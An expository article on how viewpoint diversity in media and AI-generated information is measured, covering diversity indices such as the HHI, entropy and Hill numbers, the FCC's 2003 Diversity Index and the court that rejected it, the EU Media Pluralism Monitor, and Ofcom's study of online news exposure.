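# Measuring viewpoint diversity and epistemic health in information ecosystems

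## What is being measured when people measure viewpoint diversity?

Measures of viewpoint diversity quantify how many different positions people can find in the news, search results, scientific journals or an AI system's answers. Media regulators use them to judge whether a few owners dominate a country's press. Designers of recommender systems, the software that picks which article or video a person sees next, use them to check that users don't keep getting similar items. Researchers have recently applied them to chatbots too. Most of the mathematics comes from ecology and economics, which already had methods for counting the species in a forest or the firms in a market.

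Measuring viewpoint diversity has become more pressing because AI systems now select, and sometimes write, a good part of what people read. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a survey in nine countries in which 57% of respondents had seen an AI-generated answer or summary in a search engine during the past week. In the same week, 38% had used generative AI to get information, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024, though only 9% had used it for news. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) audited 186,000 articles that about 1,500 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. An AI detector labelled 9.1% of them as partly or wholly machine-written, and very few of the articles that the researchers checked by hand disclosed the use of AI.

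If systems that generate answers dropped one minority position after another over ten years, readers probably wouldn't notice. Each person sees only their own answer, not the answers other people got or the positions that their own left out. A summary reads just as smoothly without a dissenting position, so its readers get no signal like the one subscribers get when a dissenting newspaper closes. To detect the loss, somebody would have to decide what to count and then count positions across many answers over many years.

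### Viewpoint diversity and epistemic health

Viewpoint diversity on a given question is how many distinct positions a body of sources contains, how evenly the sources represent those positions, and how far apart the positions are. It differs from diversity of topics or of people quoted, since a newspaper can cover forty topics and quote two hundred people and still present only one position on each topic. *The Unified Framework of Media Diversity* (Loecherbach, Moeller and colleagues, 2020) reviews 206 articles from two decades of research and separates these kinds of diversity for that reason, which many of the articles did not do. Only 54% of the empirical studies that used the word "diversity" or "pluralism" defined it at all.

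Most people who worry about viewpoint diversity are worried about something broader, epistemic health. The term has no standard definition, but a workable one is a society's ability to notice and correct its errors. That ability requires active dissent, independent checking and reliable evidence.

A society can have plenty of viewpoint diversity and poor epistemic health. Imagine a country with twenty theories about the cause of an epidemic, each with its own newspaper and loyal readers, but no trusted laboratory to test them. The country would score well on any count of positions, but it would stay wrong about the epidemic for a long time. Loecherbach and colleagues make a related point when they discuss science denial and anti-democratic ideas. They argue that maximum diversity is not necessarily optimal, and that someone has to judge where the limits lie.

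Low viewpoint diversity can also result from careful inquiry. Almost no medical researcher today disputes that smoking causes lung cancer, so viewpoint diversity on that question is close to zero, because people checked the claim many times and the doubts didn't hold up. The low score would be a bad sign only if doubters had stopped speaking out of fear, or if nobody had checked the claim. Counting positions doesn't distinguish these cases, since agreement produces the same score whether people reached it through evidence or pressure.

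So viewpoint diversity is at best one part of epistemic health. It is useful because a society that never hears a correct minority view is unlikely to adopt it.

### Supply, exposure, uptake and independence

Viewpoint diversity can be measured in supply (what publishers, scientists or AI systems produce), exposure (what reaches people) and uptake (what people come to know or believe as a result). Viewpoints can be lost at any of these stages, so a measure of one may be no guide to the others.

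Most research has looked at supply, which is the easiest to observe. Of the 206 articles that Loecherbach and colleagues reviewed, 142 dealt with supply alone, 40 with exposure alone and 16 with both. But exposure can be narrow even when supply is rich. A country may have a thousand political blogs while nine-tenths of its people get their news from two apps. The gap between supply and exposure has probably widened, because social media and video networks have overtaken both television and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most widely used way of getting news, according to a Reuters Institute (2026) survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. These networks show each user a personal selection, so a researcher who lists every outlet in the country still doesn't know what any particular person saw.

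Exposure doesn't guarantee uptake either. Loecherbach and colleagues separate what appears on a person's screen from what that person clicks on, reads and processes. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4% regularly click through from chatbot answers to the original sources. An answer that cites eight newspapers therefore has eight sources by one measure, but nearly all of its readers read only the summary. Uptake is also the hardest of these to measure, since it means asking people what they know and believe and working out which source they got it from.

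A fourth thing to measure is the independence of sources, which applies to supply, exposure and uptake alike. Sources are independent to the extent that they gather their evidence and reach their conclusions separately, which newspapers often don't do. Loecherbach and colleagues point to studies that compared the text of newspaper articles with news-agency reports and found the same material in many places, so the number of outlets is a poor guide to how distinct their content is.

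Newspapers are more likely to catch an error between them if they check facts independently. Suppose each of ten newspapers has a 20% chance of failing to spot a false statement by a minister. If their checks are fully independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten print one agency's report without checking, and the agency is as likely to miss it as any newspaper, the chance is 20%. Real newsrooms fall in between, because even journalists who work separately tend to share some blind spots.

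Viewpoint diversity is different from independence, though the two are easily confused. If ten laboratories run the same experiment separately and get the same result, they have no diversity of viewpoint, but their agreement is valuable because they are highly independent. Ten commentators who draw opposite conclusions from a single faulty dataset have diverse viewpoints, but they all rely on the same bad data.

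### Proxies and targets

Nobody can observe epistemic health directly, and even viewpoint diversity takes a lot of reading and judgement to assess. People therefore measure a proxy, which they hope will change along with the target, the thing they care about.

For decades the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, sought a variety of programmes and opinions but counted owners, on the theory that different owners would broadcast different views. It therefore tried to limit how many stations one owner could hold. In 1938, for example, it refused a company a second AM station in a community where that company already had one. Judge Anthony Scirica reviewed this history in his partial dissent in *Prometheus Radio Project v. Federal Communications Commission*, a 2004 appeals case about the FCC's ownership rules. He called diversity an "elusive"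 concept and noted that the FCC had sometimes allowed more common ownership. In the early 1970s it let AM and FM stations share an owner because most free-standing FM stations couldn't survive, so requiring separate owners would have left fewer stations on air.

Ownership is a reasonable proxy for viewpoint diversity. One owner of ten stations can keep a view off all of them with a single instruction, whereas ten separate owners would have to agree to exclude it. But ownership and viewpoint diversity are only loosely related, since ten owners who chase the same advertisers may well broadcast the same opinions, while a single public broadcaster may have a duty to air all sides.

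People also choose proxies for convenience. *Diversity of What?* (Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with twelve people who were building or planning recommender systems at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, all of them public service media. Even within this small field, their ideas of diversity varied greatly. The paper warns that without an agreed target, designers may define diversity by whatever data they have or can easily quantify, instead of by what they want.

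A typical study involves two inferences. The researcher counts outlets, owners, sources or claims and treats the result as a sign of viewpoint diversity. Then the researcher, or more often the reader, treats viewpoint diversity as a sign of epistemic health. Either inference can be wrong even if the other is right. Both become less reliable once somebody has a reason to raise the number, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

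### Variety, balance and disparity

The three parts of the definition of viewpoint diversity given above come from a framework for diversity in general. In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) surveyed how ecologists, economists, energy planners and others use the word, and found the same few properties each time under different names. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly the total is spread over them, and disparity is how different they are from one another. All else being equal, more of any of these properties means more diversity, but none is enough by itself.

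Stirling's examples show what goes wrong when a measure of diversity leaves out disparity or balance. Twenty species of beetle score higher on variety than fifteen species of insect, reptile and mammal, but most people would call the mixed group more diverse because the beetles lack disparity. An energy supply that draws 90% of its power from one of three very different sources has variety and disparity but lacks balance, so it is arguably less diverse than an equal mix of three sources that resemble one another more closely.

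The same holds for opinions. Twenty columnists who disagree about whether the top rate of income tax should be 40% or 41% provide variety but little disparity. A television panel with nine defenders of a war and one pacifist has disparity but poor balance. According to Loecherbach and colleagues, media researchers have mostly counted types and frequencies, and have studied balance less and disparity very little.

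Stirling also proposed a formula that includes all three properties:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ · pᵢ · pⱼ, summed over every pair of different types i and j

Here pᵢ is type i's fraction of the whole, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between types i and j. A pair adds a lot to the total when both types are common and far apart, and nothing when they are identical, since their distance is zero. In a more general version, Stirling raises the distances to a power α and the product of shares to a power β. When both powers are 1, the result is D. When α is 0, the distances drop out and only variety and balance count. When β is 0, the shares drop out, so a position held by one blogger counts as much as the government's.

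Stirling calls D a heuristic for testing how much the result changes under different assumptions about distance and weight. He thinks it unlikely that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely right way. He also warns that diversity's "apple pie" connotations make it useful to people who want to promote a weak option on other grounds.

### The standard formulas

Most published measures leave disparity out and work from the shares alone. The best known is the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. One takes each firm's percentage share, squares it, and adds up the squares:

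HHI = Σ (100 · pᵢ)²

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20, for which the HHI is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The HHI is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and near zero when there are many tiny firms, so a high HHI means low diversity. American authorities call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that. These thresholds come from merger guidelines, so they have no particular bearing on how many opinions a democracy needs.

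Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, runs in the other direction. It measures how uncertain one would be about the type of an item picked at random:

H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

If the logarithms are base 2 rather than natural, entropy is roughly the minimum average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the type of a randomly chosen item. Eight equally common types take three questions, and sixteen take four.

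That example is central to a complaint Jost made to fellow ecologists in *Entropy and diversity*. A forest with sixteen equally common species is, in any ordinary sense, twice as diverse as one with eight, but its entropy is only a third higher (4.0 against 3.0). Jost compares entropy to the radius of a sphere. The radius increases with the volume, but an engineer who uses it in an equation that calls for the volume will get a dangerous answer.

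The remedy is to convert each index into an effective number, which is the number of equally common types that would give the same score. If D types each have a share of 1/D, their entropy is ln D and their HHI is 10,000/D. An observed entropy of H therefore corresponds to e^H types, and an observed HHI corresponds to 10,000/HHI types. For instance, the Justice Department's 1,800-point threshold corresponds to about 5.6 equal firms.

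These conversions turn out to be members of one family, which the ecologist M. O. Hill described in *Diversity and Evenness* (1973) and which people now call Hill numbers:

D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

q sets how much weight rare types get. At q = 0, the formula counts the types, however rare they are. At q = 2, it gives 10,000/HHI, which depends mostly on the most common types. The formula is undefined at q = 1, where the exponent would require dividing by zero, but its result approaches e^H as q approaches 1. This limit weighs each type by its frequency, without favouring rare or common types.

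The choice of q strongly affects how visible the loss of a dissenting view is. Take a body of articles in which 99% hold one position and 1% hold another. The effective number of positions is 2 at q = 0, 1.06 at q = 1 and 1.02 at q = 2. If the dissenting 1% disappears, all three figures fall to 1. The simple count halves, while the HHI rises only from 9,802 to 10,000, a change that a researcher could easily mistake for noise. However, the simple count depends heavily on sample size. A random sample of fifty articles from the original body has a 60% chance of missing the dissenting position.

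All Hill numbers are easier to compare than entropy because splitting every type into two equal halves, and counting the halves as separate types, exactly doubles the effective number. Entropy lacks this property, and Jost shows that comparing entropies can be badly misleading. If Costa Rica and Indonesia each have fifty equally common bird species and share none, the average country holds half of the total diversity. But dividing the average entropy of the two countries by the entropy of the pooled list, as ecologists often did, gives 0.85. The same ratio for another popular index, the Gini–Simpson index (the chance that two random picks belong to different types), is 0.99, which most people would read as near-identity. Converting to effective numbers first gives a ratio of 0.50 on every index. For the same reason, two chatbots that never made the same claim could appear nearly identical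 if their entropy or Gini–Simpson scores were compared this way without conversion.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2026) studies the range of factual claims that language models make. It uses the exponential of entropy because a plain count would ignore how often each claim appeared, and raw entropy would not support statements such as "this model is twice as diverse as that one". Jost called such converted figures "true" diversities, but *Is there a "true" diversity?* (Hoffmann and Hoffmann, 2008) argues that they are not what that name suggests. "Effective number" is a safer term because it implies less.

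### Ten newspapers

The formulas can be compared using a hypothetical country with ten newspapers, each taking a different position on a question such as whether to build nuclear power stations. Each newspaper's share is its share of readers, so the figures measure exposure.

If each paper has 10% of the readers, the HHI is ten times 100, or 1,000, and every effective number is 10. If two papers then grow to 30% each while the other eight shrink to 5% each, the HHI doubles to 900 + 900 + (8 × 25) = 2,000, which is in the highly concentrated range. If the eight small papers then keep their readers but sack their energy reporters and reprint the same wire service, a news agency that sells finished articles to many papers, they become one source on the nuclear question, with 40% of the readers.

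| | Ten equal papers | Two large, eight small | Eight small papers reprint one wire service |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHI | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,400 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 2.30 | 1.92 | 1.09 |
| Number of sources (q = 0) | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Exponential of entropy (q = 1) | 10 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 divided by HHI (q = 2) | 10 | 5 | 2.9 |

In the middle column, the same ten papers amount to 10, 6.8 or 5, and all three figures are correct. The 10 is relevant to whether a determined reader could still find every position. The 5 is more informative about what a typical pair of readers is likely to have encountered. If a report gives one figure without saying which it is, the same press can look healthy or unhealthy.

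The last column is more troubling. No paper closed or changed hands, and no reader switched, so a regulator who computes the HHI from the papers' circulation would still report 2,000 and an effective number of 5, even though the number of separate sources behind the coverage has dropped to three. Somebody has to read the articles and notice that eight of them are the same to get 3,400.

### What counts as a separate view

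The formulas worked correctly in both cases. The result changed because of an earlier decision about whether to count eight mastheads with the same text as eight or as one. Every diversity index depends on a decision of this kind, which can't be made mathematically.

The doubling property shows how much measured diversity depends on the choice of categories. Suppose a researcher sorts a hundred articles on raising the minimum wage into "for" and "against" and finds fifty of each, which gives an effective number of 2. A colleague sorts the same articles by their main reason and finds four groups of twenty-five: for a rise because it reduces poverty, for it because it boosts spending, against it because it reduces employment, and against it because it raises prices. The effective number doubles to 4, although the articles are the same. Stirling makes the same observation about electricity,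 where "renewable energy" is either one source or half a dozen, depending on whether the analyst lists wind, solar, hydro and the rest separately.

One can try to avoid the problem by measuring distances between sources instead of drawing boundaries around them. Stirling's requirements for a good measure include that the score should not depend on how the items are partitioned, and his D meets this requirement in the newspaper example. If the distance between every pair of papers is 1, the press with two large and eight small papers gets a D of 0.40. If the distances among the eight small papers are 0 because they print the same text, D falls to 0.33, the same score as when they are merged into a single source. If the small papers take half of their material from the wire service, setting the distances among them at 0.5 gives a D of about 0.37, and nobody has to decide whether to count them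 as one paper or eight.

But someone now has to choose the distances. If the two large papers hold almost the same position, with a distance of 0.1 between them, D drops to 0.32 even when every small paper does its own reporting, and it isn't obvious whether that distance should be 0.1 or 0.3. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* notes that similarities can be inferred from the same data in many ways, so any index that uses them depends on an ad hoc choice. It is also unclear how much weight disparity should get relative to variety and balance. The judgement has moved from the categories to the distances, which may be an improvement because critics can at least inspect a table of distances.

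Studies that use software to sort text face the same choice, though it is less visible. Wright and colleagues broke the output of language models into single claims and grouped them with a program that tests for mutual entailment, which roughly means that two claims count as the same if each follows from the other. "The reactor closed in 2011" and "2011 was the year the reactor shut down" are one claim. "The reactor closed" and "the reactor closed because of an accident" are two, since the first follows from the second but not the other way round. The rule is clear and suits their purpose, which is to measure how much of the world's knowledge a model passes on, but it is a poor guide to viewpoints. A long essay in favour of nuclear power might contain sixty distinct claims and one position, and by this rule it would score higher than a short exchange between two people who disagree. The program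 also makes sorting errors. In the researchers' own evaluation, about 14% of the claims left out of a group should have been in it, and each such error adds to the apparent diversity.

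## Can regulators tell whether a country's media are plural?

The problem of categories is harder for regulators than for researchers, because regulators have to decide whether one company may buy another. In 2003 the FCC tried to base such decisions on a formula it called the Diversity Index, but a court sent the resulting rules back a year later. The episode is unusually well documented because the FCC published its calculations for ten local markets, and the judges who disagreed about them went through them step by step.

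Since 1975 the FCC had barred companies from owning both a daily newspaper and a full-service radio or television station in the same community. In July 2003 it replaced this ban, along with a separate rule on joint ownership of radio and television, with limits that depended on the size of the local market. A merger in a small town may leave hardly any other owners, whereas New York would still have plenty, so the FCC created an index to identify which markets were at risk. Its announcement called the index "consumer-centric".

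### How the FCC calculated the index

The FCC first surveyed people on which sources they had used for local news and current affairs in the past seven days. It used the answers to give each medium a weight: 33.8% for broadcast television, 28.8% for newspapers, 24.9% for radio and 12.5% for the internet. It then split newspapers into dailies (20.2%) and weeklies (8.6%), and the internet into cable connections (2.3%) and all other connections (10.2%). It left out magazines because few people used them for local news, and cable television because many respondents who named cable seemed to mean broadcast channels they received by cable.

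Within each medium, every outlet got the same share. New York had 23 television stations, so each had 4.3% of television, and 4.3% of 33.8% is about 1.5% of the whole market. The FCC then added up everything that one owner had, across all media, squared each owner's total and summed the squares:

Diversity Index = Σ (Σ w · n / N)², with the outer sum over owners and the inner sum over media

Here w is the medium's percentage weight, N is the number of outlets of that kind in the market, and n is the number the owner has. This is the HHI with weighted shares of outlets instead of shares of sales. ABC, for example, owned one of New York's 23 television stations and four of its 60 radio stations, which gave it a weighted share of 3.1% and added 9.8 points to the index.

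The appendices to the order, which open with the FCC's *List of Commenters*, set out the whole calculation. These are some of the entries for New York:

| Owner | Outlets | Share of the market (%) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gannett | 6 of 21 daily papers | 5.8 | 33.5 |
| Univision | 3 television and 2 radio stations | 5.2 | 27.4 |
| ABC | 1 television and 4 radio stations | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| Dutchess Community College | 1 television station | 1.5 | 2.2 |
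| New York Times Company | 1 daily paper and 1 radio station | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Weekly papers | all counted as one owner | 8.6 | 73.2 |
| Internet by cable | all counted as one owner | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Internet by other connections | all counted as one owner | 10.2 | 104.3 |

New York's total was 373, equivalent to about 27 owners with equal shares. Kansas City scored 509, Altoona in Pennsylvania 960, and Charlottesville in Virginia 1,358, or about seven equal owners.

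The last three rows of the table together contribute 183 points, nearly half of New York's score, and they contribute the same 183 points in each of the other nine markets. Much of the concentration that the FCC found in New York therefore came from its own decision to treat all weekly papers as one owner and the entire internet as two.

The FCC judged a merger by comparing the index before and after it. If owners with shares a and b combine, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², which is 2ab. In Altoona, two television stations with 5.6% each would add 64 points by merging. The town's only daily newspaper had 20.2%, so a merger between it and one of those stations would add nearly 230. The index therefore rises much more when large owners merge than when small ones do, a difference that a plain count of owners can't show.

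The FCC calculated the average increase for seven kinds of merger in markets of different sizes, then set limits based on the number of television stations in a market. It banned all joint ownership across media in markets with three or fewer stations. In markets with four to eight, it allowed most combinations, but not a newspaper with two television stations. In markets with nine or more, it allowed any combination that met the separate limits on television and radio.

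Whether a merger was legal therefore depended on the average score of towns with the same number of television stations, not on the town's own score. For markets with six to ten stations, the FCC calculated each average from a random sample of only ten markets. The averages don't fall steadily as stations are added. Markets with seven stations averaged 753 and markets with eight averaged 885, so either the samples were too small or the number of television stations is a poor guide to concentration.

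### Why the court sent it back

Critics attacked the index immediately. The Consumer Federation of America's *Abracadabra! Hocus-Pocus! Making Media Market Power Disappear With the FCC's Diversity Index* (July 2003) called it "fundamentally flawed" and said it distorted the market analysis that economists routinely do. Broadcasters and newspaper owners also sued, because they wanted fewer limits.

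The case went to the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the majority accepted that the HHI was a sensible starting point and that the FCC could limit joint ownership of newspapers and stations. But it rejected the way the FCC had adapted the HHI and used the results.

The judges objected to equal shares, which gave Dutchess Community College's television station a weight of 1.5% and the New York Times Company's newspaper and radio station a combined weight of 1.4%. To accept this, they wrote, they would have to "abandon both logic and reality". The appendices contain similar results. Gannett's six daily papers in the towns around New York had six times the weight of *The New York Times*. In Charlottesville, an educational broadcaster with two of the three television stations had a weight of 22.5%,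 more than the city's only daily paper.

The Third Circuit also objected to the weight the FCC gave the internet. In the survey, 18.8% of respondents named the internet as a source of local news, but nobody had established which websites they used. Other evidence before the FCC suggested that 62% of internet users got local news from newspapers' websites and 39% from television stations' websites. A newspaper's website doesn't add a new voice if it repeats the newspaper. The FCC had excluded cable television because it doubted that cable offered much independent local news, and the court thought the same reasoning should apply to the internet.

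The FCC's treatment of the internet made mergers look less harmful and big cities look more concentrated. Removing the internet and scaling up the other weights to total 100% increases the effect of every merger on the index by 31%. In a market with five television stations, a merger between a newspaper and one station would have raised the index by about 291 points on average, rather than the 223 the FCC reported. New York's score would have fallen from 373 to about 344, because the two large internet entries would have disappeared.

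Finally, the limits didn't match the scores. The table gives the average increase from two kinds of merger. "Half the radio stations" means half the number one owner was allowed to hold locally.

| Television stations in the market | Newspaper, one television station and half the radio stations (allowed) | Newspaper and two television stations (banned) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 393 | 376 |
| 6 | 340 | 357 |
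| 7 | 247 | 242 |
| 8 | 314 | 308 |

In three of the four rows, the FCC allowed the merger that did more damage by its own measure. The gaps are small, and the court would probably have objected little if the FCC had banned both combinations or allowed both. It was willing to let the FCC set the threshold for too large an increase, although the industry had argued for 400 points and consumer groups for 100. But it wanted the FCC to apply that threshold consistently.

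The FCC had told the public that it was considering a new measure, but it hadn't published the index for comment before relying on it. The Third Circuit advised it to do so next time and took the index's many flaws as evidence that withholding it had done harm. This seems right, since anyone who knew New York could have quickly spotted the problem with the community college.

### The case for a blunt tool

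In his dissent, Chief Judge Scirica thought that his colleagues were asking for more precision than the subject allows. The FCC had itself called the index "a blunt tool" and said that the limits ultimately rested on the agency's own judgement. In his view, the index was a rough aid, and some numerical support was better than none for a rule that the FCC hadn't substantially changed in nearly thirty years. The majority replied that the FCC hadn't identified anything besides the index that had shaped the limits.

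Scirica also had an answer to the puzzle of the 393 and the 376. The FCC had argued that the public gains most when a newspaper joins with its first television station, because the two can share reporters, and gains less from a second. There was some evidence for a benefit, since newspaper-owned network affiliates broadcast 21.9 hours of local news and public affairs a week, against 14.9 hours for affiliates owned by neither newspapers nor the networks. A merger could therefore reduce the number of owners but increase local reporting, and an index built on ownership shares wouldn't measure the increase in reporting. However, the majority pointed out that this explained why a second station was worse than a first, but not why the FCC had put a merger worth 393 points in the same permitted group as mergers worth far fewer.

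His defence of equal shares quoted the economist Bruce Owen, who argued that a regulator of ideas should care about what people can find, not what is currently popular. A measure based on audiences gives almost no weight to a new and unpopular idea, which may turn out to be the important one. Popularity also changes. A radio station can switch from classic rock to news but can't become a television station, which is why the FCC used survey data to compare media but not to compare outlets. And if the FCC had measured audiences for local news, it would have had to decide which programmes were news, including whether film reviews counted. Many people would prefer that a government agency didn't make such decisions.

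Owen's argument is a good reason to measure supply, but the FCC didn't do that consistently. It used exposure to weigh television against newspapers, but ignored it when weighing television stations against each other. The community college station's 1.5% is therefore hard to interpret. It is far more than the station's likely share of the audience, but it doesn't count the station as one voice among many either. Separate figures for the number of independent local newsrooms and the concentration of their audience would have been clearer. Regulating by equal shares would also let anyone lower the index by launching outlets that nobody watches.

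The FCC's *2006 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2008) presumptively allowed joint ownership of newspapers and broadcasters only in the largest markets, and only where there was competition and "numerous voices". In November, the FCC (2026) published a rule repealing the national cap, which stopped a company from owning television stations that together reached more than 39% of the national audience. The agency will now review such deals individually. According to Roll Call's *FCC opens door to larger local broadcast ownership groups* (2026), critics say the FCC has no authority to lift the cap.

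Individual review avoids absurd weightings, because officials can see that a college station shouldn't count as much as *The New York Times*. But it also makes their reasoning harder to check. The court could find the flaws in the Diversity Index because the FCC had written down the index's weights. In 2003 the FCC preferred fixed limits for most of its ownership rules, saying they made outcomes more predictable, transparent and consistent.

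### The Media Pluralism Monitor

The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF), at the European University Institute in Florence, has tried a much broader measure. Its *Media Pluralism Monitor* assesses European Union member states and some candidate countries every year. According to the CMPF, the project produces 31 country reports and combines about 200 variables per country into 20 indicators, which are grouped into four areas. The EU co-funds the Monitor, and the European Commission cites it in its annual report on the rule of law. The latest edition came out on 29 June 2026.

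The fundamental protection area covers legal guarantees such as freedom of expression, access to information and an independent media authority. Market plurality covers who owns the media, whether the owners are known, and whether news organisations can support themselves financially without giving in to pressure from advertisers. Political independence includes the position of public broadcasters and the ways governments can influence coverage. Social inclusiveness covers media access for women, minorities and people with disabilities, and how well the public understands the media.

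The National Media and Infocommunications Authority, Hungary's media regulator and one of the Monitor's critics, describes the scoring in detail in *Evaluation of Media Freedom Reports Published in 2025* (2025). In each country, a local team of experts answers the 200 questions, and each answer becomes a number between 0 (low risk) and 1 (high risk). Yes-or-no questions give 0 or 1, some questions allow a middle answer of 0.5, and questions about quantities have thresholds fixed in advance. The researchers average the answers into subindicators, the subindicators into indicators, and the indicators into the four areas, and express the results as percentages. They keep every score between 3% and 97% to avoid suggesting that a risk is entirely absent or certain.

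The risk scale had three levels until 2025 and now has six: very low (below 17%), low (17 to 33%), medium-low (34 to 50%), medium-high (51 to 66%), high (67 to 83%) and very high (above 83%).

The Monitor lets the local team decide whether missing data are themselves a sign of poor transparency and, if so, score the gap as a risk of up to 1. If nobody in a country knows who owns the newspapers, a simpler index would have to leave the question out, and the country would benefit from its secrecy.

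A low score means that the Monitor's researchers found few threats to pluralism. They don't count the positions that newspapers take, so the score is at most a proxy for viewpoint diversity. But the Monitor does measure several things that matter for epistemic health and that an index of ownership would leave out, such as whether reporters can protect their sources.

### Denmark's average

Denmark shows what happens when so many things go into one number. The CMPF's *Denmark 2026* (2026) gives these results:

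| Area | Risk score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental protection | 17% | Low |
| Market plurality | 62% | Medium-high |
| Political independence | 24% | Low |
| Social inclusiveness | 33% | Low |
| Overall | 34% | Medium-low |

The overall score is the plain average of the other four. A country with 34% in every area would get the same overall score as Denmark but have quite different problems. In Denmark, a few companies and broadcasters dominate the audience, particularly in television and national news. Google and Meta take a large part of advertising money, and local papers are struggling. But Danish law protects journalists well and politicians mostly leave the media alone, so Denmark's three good scores offset its bad one.

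The offset could be large. If Denmark's score for market plurality rose from 62% to the maximum of 97%, its overall score would be about 43%, which is still medium-low. The effect is stronger for individual indicators. Each area has five, so each of the 20 indicators counts for a twentieth of the overall score. If one of them, plurality of media providers, went from the lowest possible risk to the highest, the overall score would rise by less than five points.

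Averaging makes sense when a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another, as is sometimes true of the media. For example, strong, editorially independent public broadcasters may do a lot to protect a country whose private press has few owners. But good access for people with disabilities, though valuable, can't replace a second national newspaper. For a reader who wants to know whether Danes could lose a source of news, the relevant figure is the 62% rather than the 34%.

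Even the 62% is hard to interpret, because part of Denmark's concentration comes from the success of its public service broadcasters, DR and TV 2. The CMPF credits the mix of public and private media with giving Danes diverse and accessible news, but notes that it also entrenches established players. Danes disagree about DR's impartiality. Whether its dominance reduces viewpoint diversity depends on how many positions it airs, and finding that out would require watching its programmes.

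### Who fills in the questionnaire?

The results depend a lot on who answers the 200 questions. The National Media and Infocommunications Authority complains that everyone on the Hungarian team, apart from one researcher from the European University Institute, worked for a single organisation, Mérték Media Monitor. It also says there are no rules for choosing team members and that the report on Hungary relies mostly on sources from one side. The Media Pluralism Monitor also has a panel of outside experts in each country, which the authority considers more diverse. But the panel does no scoring, the local team may disregard its comments, and in Hungary it reviewed the answers to only 16 of the 200 questions.

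The authority has a stake in Hungary's score, which depends partly on whether the Monitor judges the authority to be independent and effective. It has also criticised most of the other organisations that rate Hungarian media freedom, including Freedom House and Reporters Without Borders. Its claims are therefore worth checking carefully, but some are plainly fair. For example, it points out that Freedom House gave Hungary two points out of four for media independence, the same as India, where Freedom House's own report describes death threats against journalists. A scale with five possible scores is too coarse to separate the two countries. The authority praises the Monitor's move from three levels of risk to six for the same reason.

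The Monitor's method partly addresses this criticism. It uses the same questions and thresholds in every country, and many of the questions are factual, such as what a law says. The authority knows where the team members work because the Monitor names them. Freedom House doesn't do this for individual country reports. The Monitor also has panels of outside experts for questions that call for subjective judgement. Hungary's report goes to another media researcher for peer review as well, which the Monitor's rules require for some countries, such as those where earlier editions found high risk.

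A rough calculation shows how much bias might matter. Suppose the Hungarian team was too harsh by half a point on all 16 questions that went to the panel. If every question counted equally, which is only approximately true, the overall score would rise by 16 × 0.5 / 200, or four percentage points, about a quarter of the width of one risk level. But if all 16 questions belonged to one area, which has about 50, that area's score would rise by 16 points, nearly a whole level. The overall score is therefore fairly robust to a biased team, but the area scores, which are more informative, are less so.

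More experts help only to the extent that they judge independently, just as ten newspapers that print one agency's report provide only one account. The Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), a Swedish research project that rates democracies, typically asks about 25 experts per country and uses a statistical model to adjust for differences in their standards. The National Media and Infocommunications Authority cites the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, who argue that such a model can't remove an error that all the experts share. For example, if a wave of news stories about democratic decline makes all the experts gloomier, all their scores fall together.

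The authority wants teams with more diverse views. That would make the results more credible to Hungary's government, but a team split between the government's supporters and its critics might produce middling scores regardless of the facts. The Monitor could test its scores better by having two teams code the same country independently and publishing how often they agreed. If they agreed on most questions about law and ownership and disagreed about editorial independence, readers would know which scores to trust.

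### What people see online

Neither the Diversity Index nor the Monitor records what individuals read. *Measuring the diversity of news content online* (2025), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, tracked the browsers of about 8,500 UK internet users for a month in autumn 2021 and collected the news headlines they viewed. Software grouped similar headlines into topics. The researchers then calculated how diverse each person's topics were and compared this with whether the person usually reached news through online intermediaries (search engines, social media and news aggregators) or through public service broadcasters.

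People who relied more on intermediaries saw news from more outlets but on fewer topics. The association with fewer topics was clearest for social media and search engines. People who got more of their online news from public service broadcasters saw a wider range of topics.

Counting outlets can overstate the diversity of a person's news. Earlier studies mostly used this measure, and found that intermediaries were at least as good for diversity as going directly to a news site. But someone who follows links from social media may visit fifteen newspapers in a month and read about the same football transfer in each. A regulator who looked only at the number of outlets would conclude that this person read a wide range of news.

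But diversity of topics isn't diversity of viewpoints, and studies that looked directly at politics had results more favourable to intermediaries. Ofcom cites an American study by Flaxman, Goel and Rao, which found that people who reached articles through search and social media were more segregated by ideology, but also saw more from the opposing side. A British study by Fletcher, Kalogeropoulos and Nielsen found much the same. News that people reached directly was more centrist and less likely to challenge their opinions.

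It's also unclear whether intermediaries cause the narrowing that Ofcom found. Perhaps people who are interested in only a few subjects don't visit broadcasters' websites. German research by Jürgens and Stark gives some reason to suspect this. Heavier users of search engines and certain social media had less diverse news than other people, but when the researchers followed the same people over time, each person's news became more diverse as they used intermediaries more. If this holds in Britain, steering people away from intermediaries could make their news less diverse, even though people who avoid intermediaries currently read more diverse news.

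Ofcom draws no conclusions about causes, and it lists other limits. The participants had agreed to let researchers track them, which may make them unusual, and the data didn't include what they watched on television or read on paper. The researchers also couldn't see which articles appeared inside social media apps, only which ones people seemed to reach from them. This is a serious gap in a study of exposure on social media, since many users read the headline in the feed and never click. The data also come from 2021, before chatbots began to answer questions about the news.

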